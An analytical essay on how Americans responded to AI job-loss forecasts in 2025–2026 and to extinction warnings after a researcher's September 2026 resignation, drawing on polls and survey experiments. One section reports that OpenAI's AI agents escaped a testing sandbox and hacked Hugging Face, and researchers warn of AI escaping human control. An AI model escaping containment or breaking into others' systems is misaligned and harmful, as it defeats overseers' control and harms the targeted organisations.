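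Amodei had softened his tone earlier that month. He now said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Commentators linked this to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made its use cheaper. Cheaper legal advice might likewise lead people to buy far more of it. But if every lawyer becomes ten times as productive, people must buy ten times as much legal work to keep all the lawyers busy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, adds that such adjustments take time, and Amodei says AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

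He was less reassuring by June, when he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Chris Olah, another founder of Anthropic, had spoken at the Vatican in May of "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Headlines saying that both companies had abandoned their forecasts were therefore right about OpenAI but not about Anthropic.

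Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) notes that the softer tone came just before both companies were expected to go public, and amid growing consumer hostility to AI. Critics had long said that gloomy forecasts were good advertising. A company about to sell shares has an equally good reason to sound cheerful, so the change of tone is weak evidence of which forecast is correct.

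By August, reassurance was common. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* lists Huang's view that bosses were using AI as an excuse for layoffs, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's prediction that AI will "create a labor shortage". Zuckerberg was also promising new industries and jobs.

It is too early to judge Amodei's original forecast, which runs until May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. In September his team published three scenarios for 2030, which Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarises. In the mildest, AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks and hardly affects employment. In the middle one, it does 12 percent and unemployment is 4.6 percent. Unemployment reaches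 Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario, where AI does nearly a third of all work, unemployment is almost 12 percent and white-collar employment falls by more than a fifth.

The economists give no odds for these scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the team might be underestimating how much AI will speed up technological progress. The model also omits recessions and advanced robots, either of which could raise unemployment further. The 2025 forecast has kept circulating. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) presented it as news on 25 November 2026.

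### What the job polls ask

Pollsters have asked Americans about jobs in the country, jobs in their household and their own jobs. McClain and Park report Pew's results on the country, from the same June 2026 survey as Pew's latest concerned-or-excited figure. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the country and respondents' own jobs, using telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,397 adults in March. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in June. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a probability sample of 1,330 citizens in February and March. The largest survey is Anthropic (2026), for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people from an opt-in panel in late 2025.

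| Whose job | Poll | Answer | Percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The country's | McClain and Park, June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 71 (64 in 2024) |
| The country's | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | AI is likely to reduce the number of job opportunities | 70 (56 in April 2025) |
| Not specified | Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Worried about job loss from AI | 64 |
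| The household's | Reuters, June 2026 | Worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | 53 |
| One's own | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Worried about losing their job or hours to AI | 41 of the employed |
| One's own | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 30 of the employed (21 in April 2025) |

The increases since 2024 and 2025 are too large to be due to chance. Pew Research Center found a rise of seven points, and its 2026 sample has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Quinnipiac found a 14-point rise in only eleven months.

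None of the national survey questions closely matches Amodei's forecast, however. Pew asks about the next twenty years, so someone who expects a slow decline in bank teller jobs could truthfully choose "fewer jobs". In these questions, Pew and Quinnipiac also ask what people expect, and people may expect job losses without being much bothered by them. Anthropic did ask about worry, but it counted everyone who scored 2 or more on a five-point scale, so its 64 percent includes people who are only slightly worried. It also asked which harms people felt personally concerned by, and respondents might have been thinking of either the nation's jobs or their own.

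An August 2026 survey by Anthropic comes closer to testing whether people expect a catastrophe. The company asked 10,980 Americans five questions, including how capable AI would be, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Its economists fed the answers into their model. The typical respondent's answers implied unemployment of around 5 percent in 2030, and only about one in ten held views in line with the extreme scenario. Respondents did not name an unemployment rate, and a different model might have produced a different one. Still, most Americans who expect fewer jobs apparently do not expect anything like the collapse that Amodei described.

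### Why people fear more for others than for themselves

In the same Quinnipiac survey, 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned about their own job, and 48 percent were not concerned at all. This gap existed before Amodei's forecast. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in April that Americans expected job losses but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

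Arithmetic explains part of the gap. If everyone correctly believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten, all of them would tell Pew they expected fewer jobs, but nine in ten could consistently feel safe in their own. The household figure should fall between the national and personal figures, because a household can contain several workers. If each of two earners independently had a 30 percent chance of being worried, at least one would be worried in 51 percent of such couples. That is close to the 53 percent that Reuters reports, although many households have one earner or none, and people living together often share their worries.

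Retired people, who can be gloomy about the labour market without having a job to lose, don't explain the rest, because people with jobs are just as gloomy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities.

People's knowledge of their own jobs probably matters more. A bookkeeper knows which clients lose their receipts and which need a phone call, and can see how badly a machine would handle them. She knows other people's jobs mainly from the news, where they look simpler. People may also dislike imagining their own misfortune. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, observed that people seem readier to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out in it. A poll can't distinguish accurate knowledge of one's own job from wishful thinking, because both lead to the same answer.

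The two questions about people's own jobs also differ. Annenberg included reduced hours, while Quinnipiac asked about a job becoming "obsolete". Reduced hours are a smaller loss than a whole job and easier to imagine, which could account for much of the difference between 41 and 30 percent. Both questions come close to measuring what psychologists call *job insecurity*, a worker's perceived risk of losing the present job, whatever the cause. A separate body of research covers its effects on health.

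The gap between expecting fewer jobs in general and worrying about one's own is especially wide among young adults. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81 percent of Generation Z, born from 1997 on, expected fewer job opportunities, more than any other generation. Yet Annenberg's detailed results imply that only about a third of working adults under 30 were worried about their own job or hours, compared with nearly half of those aged 30 to 49. The samples are small, with 222 people under 30, but the difference is probably real. One explanation is that many people in their early twenties are in jobs they don't intend to keep. A student who works in a café may not fear losing that job but be very afraid of not finding the next one. Polls about the respondent's present job would not measure this fear, even though the forecasts are most alarming for entry-level work.

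### The labour market so far

The job losses that Amodei described have not shown up in national statistics. The unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, the same rate that Our Today's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* gives for July 2025. Employers added 172,000 jobs in May 2026, according to Konduparty (2026).

A steady national unemployment rate could hide rising unemployment in particular occupations, so economists compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. McCrory found that workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not seen unemployment worsen relative to other workers. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found that the length of time people in exposed jobs stay unemployed had not changed significantly since ChatGPT's release. Stanford researchers found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mostly in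 the sectors least exposed to AI. McCrory works for the company whose chief executive made the forecast, but his conclusion contradicts it and agrees with the outside researchers' findings.

Layoffs are the evidence people hear about most. Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 American job cuts in 2025, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in the Miami Herald. That is about one for every 3,000 of the country's more than 160 million workers. Technology companies cut jobs faster in 2026, with more than 115,000 layoffs by late May compared with 124,000 in all of 2025. These totals include layoffs for every reason, not just AI.

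Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are hard to trust. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI had become a convenient explanation for any staff cut, and that layoffs help to pay for AI, which is expensive. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in a year when it planned to spend at least $125 billion, largely on AI. Workers laid off to fund AI have in one sense lost their jobs because of it, even though it hasn't taken over their work.

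The evidence is more worrying for young people. McCrory himself notes that employers have hired fewer young workers into highly exposed jobs over the past year. Digital Applied (2026) summarises research showing a 14 percent fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found work in exposed occupations, a result only just distinguishable from chance. The Miami Herald cites a report that hiring of new graduates at the largest technology companies is down nearly 50 percent from before the pandemic, but that period includes a hiring boom and its end, so AI's part in the decline is unclear. These signs agree with the first stage Axios described, in which companies stop opening positions, but they are still far from the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

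Slow adoption is probably the main reason AI has had so little effect on employment despite its capabilities. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reports that people use AI for only a fraction of the work it could do. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, about 6 percent of Americans used it daily both at work and at home. Companies have also run into high costs, and Uber's chief operating officer said in May that its spending on AI was getting "harder to justify". In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (NPR, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he expects AI to become "really, really good" but to enter the economy more slowly.

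Worry about jobs is about the future, so it can be reasonable even when the labour market is healthy. AI's abilities are growing quickly, and a worker who starts worrying only after the unemployment rate rises will be too late to prepare. But the figures are evidence against the idea that Americans became more worried because many of them, or many people they know, had already lost work to AI.

### Forecasts or events

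Most of the pessimism about jobs predates the executives' best-known forecasts. In 2024, Pew found that 64 percent of Americans expected fewer jobs, and Quinnipiac found 56 percent in April 2025, a month before Amodei's interview. Those shares later rose to 71 percent in Pew's polling and 70 percent in Quinnipiac's. Even if the forecasts caused all of the increase, they would account for 7 percentage points in Pew's polling and 14 in Quinnipiac's.

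Amodei's interview, his January essay, Suleyman's prediction and Shumer's viral post all came between the two Quinnipiac polls, and any of them could have contributed to the increase. But so could other changes during those eleven months. Employers announced tens of thousands of layoffs that they attributed to AI, coding agents became far more capable, and the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent. To separate the effect of the forecasts from these other causes, Quinnipiac would have had to repeat its question in June 2025, just after Amodei's interview, and again in the weeks before and after Shumer's post.

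The retreat from these forecasts in mid-2026 offers a weak test of whether they were sustaining the worry. If they were, reassurance from the same executives might be expected to reduce it. Pew recorded its 71 percent in late June, about a month after Altman's admission. Annenberg questioned largely the same respondents in the spring and again in June and July, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell only from 42 to 39 percent. But a retraction seldom gets as much attention as the original claim, and Amodei had already resumed his warnings in June, so forecasts could still be keeping worry high.

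Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area did rise sharply between the two Annenberg surveys, from 49 to 61 percent. A data centre is a local project that affects electricity bills and water, and opponents can organise against it. The difference suggests that a concrete development nearby can change opinion within months while statements about the economy's future do not, although news coverage and political campaigns may also have driven the change.

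Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analysed written answers from 80,508 users of Claude. About a fifth voiced concern about economic displacement. People in the quarter of jobs with the most measured AI use mentioned a threat to their own role three times as often as those in the quarter with the least. Early-career workers were also more worried than senior ones.

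This difference in worry could come from experience with AI or from the forecasts themselves. Amodei predicted losses in entry-level work in technology, finance and law. A junior programmer has watched AI write code and has also read that her job is the first to go, and both would make her worried. Comparing her worry with a primary school teacher's can't show which mattered more.

A more helpful result from the same survey is that, among people whose work AI had not slowed down, those who reported the biggest increases in speed were the most likely to feel threatened. They knew how much faster they worked from their own experience, not from executives, and some apparently concluded that their jobs were at risk. The result has weaknesses, since Claude inferred occupations, speed and worry from what people happened to write, and programmers may report both large gains and more fear because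 of their field. Still, it is the best evidence here that some worry comes from using AI.

Anthropic's survey of the general public appears to contradict the study of Claude users. In the survey, 54 percent of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use it at all. Both findings can be true, because the survey covered job loss in general, while the study covered threats to users' own roles. People who already like AI are also more likely to use it daily, and they may have been less worried from the start. Among the working people in Annenberg's survey, heavy users and non-users were about equally worried about their own jobs.

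Political party makes a bigger difference. According to Reuters, 61 percent of Democrats worried about AI taking a job in their household, compared with 47 percent of Republicans, while age, sex and education made little difference. In Annenberg's survey, half of employed Democrats worried about their own job or hours, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans. Democrats and Republicans tend to have different occupations, but graduates and others worried about equally, so occupation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some of it probably reflects how each party's supporters feel about technology companies, or about the economy under a Republican president. If so, the forecasts and layoffs don't fully explain what people say about their own jobs.

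Neither explanation easily accounts for the pessimism of blue-collar workers. The forecasts and most of the layoffs that companies blamed on AI concerned office work, yet blue-collar workers were as pessimistic as white-collar workers about job opportunities in general. They may have heard only the broad message that AI takes jobs, which factory workers had good reason to believe long before Amodei's interview.

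Judging by the polls, the forecasts may have added to an old worry, especially in the year to March 2026. But the polls do not support Axios's stronger claim that predictions of a job-loss bloodbath are "clearly" behind the public mood.

### Few signs of changed behaviour

Forecasts can change what people do as well as how they feel, and some changes could be good, such as saving more or learning useful skills. Amodei and Shumer both wanted their audiences to prepare. Shumer's advice covered savings, debt, retraining, children's education and daily practice with AI, all of which researchers might measure.

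The polls described above measured expectations and worries, not whether anyone saved more, changed degree or retrained because of AI. A parent who told Quinnipiac in March that AI would reduce job opportunities may or may not have acted on that belief. Students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he spoke about AI at their graduation in May 2026. Their reaction showed how they felt, but it isn't evidence that students changed what they studied because of AI, since they had already finished their degrees.

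Pollsters have tracked only one item on Shumer's list, the use of AI, and the results do not suggest a rush to follow his advice. Quinnipiac found that 27 percent of adults had used AI for school or work projects by March 2026, up from 24 percent eleven months earlier, a change within the margin of error. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who used or interacted with AI almost every day fell from 22 percent in the weeks after his essay to 16 percent that summer. Among adults under 30, it fell from 25 to 14 percent. School holidays may explain much of the fall among the young, and neither Annenberg survey measured use before the essay appeared. But if millions of readers had started using AI for an hour a day for six months, as Shumer urged, the increase would probably still be visible.

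These figures also can't settle whether forecasts drive students away from software engineering, as Huang complains. Such students might be passing up a field with a growing number of openings. In May 2026, the jobs site Indeed had over 18 percent more openings for software engineers than a year earlier, while openings of all kinds were down 4.3 percent. The software engineering total does not show how many jobs were open to beginners, which a student choosing a degree would most need to know.

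## The extinction warnings of September 2026

By August 2026, several technology leaders were telling Americans not to worry about losing their jobs to AI. A few weeks later, some of the industry's researchers warned that AI might kill everyone. These warnings reached many more people than earlier ones, and pollsters surveyed the public within days. If extinction warnings change what Americans think about AI, the change should be easiest to see in September 2026.

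### A resignation and the replies to it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in posts on X, several of which appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities and can build still better versions of itself. He said the people developing it sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

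His opening post passed 150 million views in about two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives much lower figures for earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million.

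As with Shumer's essay, views overstate the number of readers, and many of Coxon's readers presumably live outside the United States. But people who never open X probably heard about him too, because he appeared on CNN and the BBC, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) describes a local arts reporter asking her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

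Lichtenberg offers an unflattering explanation for why this post spread when similar ones had not. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem plausible and the people it convinces repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and an accident of timing can start it. Coxon's huge audience is therefore no reason to think he is more likely to be right than Sharma. The size of that audience does matter to the charge of spreading fear, because the warning reached many people who would never have looked for it.

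Colleagues quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints his full reply, in which he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

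Support also came from outside Anthropic. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, said that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

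On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on AI companies to deliberately slow the growth of their systems' abilities. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it. People following the news that week saw the heads of rival companies agree that a resigning employee's concerns had some merit, although supporting a slowdown is not the same as predicting extinction.

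The public heard different accounts of how soon the danger might come, however. In their posts, Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. In a BBC interview on 12 September, Coxon gave two years as his worst case, and as little as six months in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents. Axios had told its readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat.

### Officials and scientists who rejected the claim

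President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing the AI race, and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, said Terminator scenarios distract from real problems.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026) argues that Coxon's confidence rests on technology that does not exist, and that people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen. He cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule it out either. Hamiel thinks people wrongly treat such uncertainty as evidence of danger. Hubinger's 10 percent,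 like Hinton's, is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. Axios' reporters conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

Politicians responded faster than they had to earlier warnings. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who strongly favours racing China on AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed, as Axios reported on 10 September. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his proposal for an AI "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to him.

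Americans heard the warning and the president's rejection of it at almost the same time, so the polls that followed measured their reaction to both.

### What Americans told pollsters

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. Asked about the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity, 17 percent said it was almost certain, 20 percent called it significant and 26 percent called it moderate, according to SmarterArticles. Many reports rounded the total of 63 percent to two thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

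Landymore's title goes well beyond these answers, in which respondents rated a risk rather than describing their feelings. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also turned that judgement into an emotion, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed closer to what people had said. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might well call that risk moderate, given the stakes.

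The 17 percent who were almost certain would be about 45 million adults. If that many people expected AI to kill them and their families soon, the effects on saving, work and family plans would be easy to see. But "someday" sets no date, so some may have been thinking of the distant future. In most polls, a few people also pick the most dramatic answer without much thought.

A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). Because the wording was "could potentially", respondents could say they were concerned even if they thought the threat was unlikely.

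Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two percent said humans and 33 percent said AI agents. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about AI escaping human control, but even after weeks of publicity, most Americans worried more about people misusing it. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in mid-September that most were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

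### Looking for a change in opinion

These numbers can show an effect of the warnings only when compared with similar data from before 8 September. SmarterArticles writes that the September week "did move the numbers", apparently by comparing Politico's poll with an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) provides a second possible baseline, a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026.

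| Poll | Answer | Percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53 |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63 |
| Politico, September 2026 | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37 |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73 |

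The table can show either a rise or a fall in belief, depending on which figures are compared. A rise from 53 to 63 percent would suggest that the warnings had an effect, but the 63 percent includes people who chose "moderate risk", which may mean much less than "somewhat likely". Without them, belief falls from 53 to 37 percent. If the starting point is Jain's 27 percent instead, 37 percent is a rise.

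The two earlier polls also differ from each other by 26 points. Belief in extinction is very unlikely to have halved in eight months while other polls showed Americans becoming more negative about AI, so the gap probably comes from the wording and who took part. For example, "destroy humanity" could include the collapse of civilisation, while "extinct" means nobody survives. If differences between polls can produce a gap of 26 points, we can learn very little about Coxon from a gap of 10 points between two other polls.

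Quinnipiac provides a better test because it repeated a question from an earlier poll. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent did, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed". The extinction warning did not make Americans noticeably more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

The March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Opinion on this question therefore changed considerably within a year, during a period of job forecasts, layoffs and rapid progress in AI, but hardly changed when extinction dominated the news.

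Quinnipiac's question, like Pew's, is about daily life, so it could miss a rise in belief in extinction. The two polls were also six months apart, so opinion could have improved over the summer and worsened again in September.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45 to 44 percent. The comparison covers more than three years, so it can't show how much of the liberals' 19-point rise came in the last few weeks.

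Conservatives had plenty of chances to hear extinction warnings over those years, and right-leaning outlets gave extinction and loss of control more attention than left-leaning ones did. If hearing warnings were enough to make people worry, conservatives should have become more worried too. Politics better explains the contrast between the two groups. Many liberals may have come to see AI companies as allies of a president they dislike, while many conservatives trusted the president's view that losing to China was the bigger danger.

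Party seems to affect worry more than belief. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain. A few days later, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people who hear the same warning can give similar answers about whether it might come true and still differ greatly in how much it bothers them.

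### The break-ins of that summer

Even a clear jump in September would have had another obvious explanation, because that summer AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Forlini thinks the incident helped Coxon's post spread so far by giving people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. In July, after reports of the escape, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

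People who read about the break-in had reason to be afraid even if they had never heard of Coxon. The break-in and the warnings may also have reinforced each other, since a warning that AI might one day escape human control is harder to dismiss a few weeks after AI agents broke into another company's systems. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which covers both the events and the people commenting on them. No poll taken after September can separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings.

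Americans had also been turning against the industry for everyday reasons. Lichtenberg reports that three trackers found opinion on data centres shifting to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent were worried about rising electricity rates. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon addressed a public already angry at AI companies, unlike Hinton when he left Google in 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

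To isolate the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have needed to survey the same people in late August and late September, and to ask the second time what they had heard. People who had missed the news about Coxon would then have served as a rough comparison group.

### The suspicion of marketing

Some critics thought the September warnings were advertising. Hamiel argues that if AI can wipe out humanity, it must be powerful, and powerful AI attracts investors. He adds that the companies would have tried to silence or contradict Coxon if his message had hurt them. Axios also reports a suspicion that established companies want regulation because it would burden their smaller rivals.

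Coxon's conduct fits this theory poorly. He told Axios that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he never owned them and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also said that neither company acts responsibly, which would be an odd way to promote them. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared". His statement is weaker evidence than Coxon's departure, because saying he would give up shares is easier than giving them up.

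The executives' motives are harder to judge. Both companies had been preparing to sell shares to the public, but *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman then said OpenAI would not do so in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. This doesn't settle much, because a delay is expensive if investors are eager to buy but convenient if they are not. The companies' failure to attack Coxon doesn't settle much either, because trying to silence him would have looked like an admission that he was right.

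Most of the public did not share Hamiel's suspicion. In Politico's poll, 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, while about half thought the leaders meant it. This matters to the charge of spreading fear because the warnings would have frightened Americans much less if most had dismissed them as a sales pitch.

Trust in the leaders was low despite the belief that they were sincere. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none at all. Only 3 percent had a lot. These results are compatible. People tend to believe a statement that seems to go against the speaker's interest, even if they dislike the speaker. If they believe a man who says his product may kill everyone, they have a reason to distrust him for continuing to build it. Coxon's accusation of recklessness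 may also have reduced trust, but Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Distrust could also make the warnings more frightening. Passengers who learn of a fault in their plane are calmer if they trust the pilot. Most Americans who saw a serious risk from AI probably had little trust in the people in charge of it.

### Support for a pause and for safety rules

Support for safety rules was much more widespread than belief in extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports from the same poll that 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 percent put innovation first. More people wanted standards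 than were concerned about human survival, so many must have had other dangers in mind, such as fraud or unsafe chatbots for children.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico found that 48 percent agreed AI was already good enough and that companies should pause its development, while 31 percent wanted to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted slower development but not an end to it. Many who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have accepted Amodei's more moderate proposal.

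These answers bear on Yann LeCun's claim that catastrophic warnings leave people feeling helpless. Someone who believed that nothing could prevent disaster would have little reason to care about safety standards. However, a frightened person may favour regulation and still feel helpless because they doubt that Congress will ever pass it.

SmarterArticles argues that the belief has hardly affected what people do. Its main example is a London protest of about 300 people, which organisers called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety. But the march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so its size cannot show how people responded to him. The article also cites the October 2025 poll, in which 85 percent of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. The poll shows that people can be content to use a technology that many of them say may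 destroy humanity. It does not show whether their belief is shallow, or sincere but easy to set aside during a working day.

### Reports of distress

Journalists soon found people who were not setting the warnings aside. For CNN's *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) spoke to Molly Kinder, who had just dropped her children off at elementary school when she saw the warnings on social media and stopped abruptly in the street. Critics of the warnings have this kind of reaction in mind, and the warnings clearly caused hers, because she was reading the posts at that moment.

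Coleman quotes the therapist Mark Wilkes, who describes a less specific feeling he calls "techistential dread," a kind of vertigo about whether each new advance will help people or threaten them. Candice Thompson, the Silicon Valley therapist, said that clients who don't work in technology were bringing her the same fears. Both accounts appeared within a month of Coxon's resignation, but neither therapist blamed his warning specifically. Wilkes was talking about the pace of technology in general, which would be unsettling even without warnings from people at Anthropic.

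A few people changed their behaviour. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the Chicago columnist Neil Steinberg mentions one neighbour who confided how worried she was and another who was storing freeze-dried food. Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and had looked at property in the countryside. His posts can't have caused their fear, since they work on the technology and were afraid before he wrote them.

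Forlini criticizes how Coxon worded his warning. He named no project to shut down, published no documents and proposed no law, so she thinks he is "more likely to create anxiety than change". The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "fomenting fear" for much the same reason. Four days later, Amodei's essay answered part of this complaint by proposing something for the companies to do, but the public could still do little except worry or write to Congress.

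The closest thing to a count comes from Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026), published on 23 September, which reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. Thriveworks sells therapy, so it has a commercial interest in finding anxious people, yet its figure is far below the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. Feeling anxious about AI also does not by itself amount to clinical anxiety.

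Press reports like these show that some people were badly frightened, but they are a poor guide to how many, because reporters rarely write about people who read Coxon's post and went to work as usual. They also don't follow people long enough to show whether Kinder was still afraid a month later or had lost any sleep.

National polls have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a reaction that is rare but still affects many people. If the warnings upset one American adult in a thousand enough to see a therapist, that would be more than 250,000 people, and therapists across the country would notice. A poll of 1,000 adults would, on average, include one of them.

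## Experiments that show people warnings about AI

The polls of September 2026 could not isolate the effect of the extinction warnings. Survey experiments can test a warning's effect directly, but most measure whether people believe what they read, and very few measure how people feel afterwards.

### What five headlines can do

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). It consisted of three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not later change them to fit the results.

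In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present dangers such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

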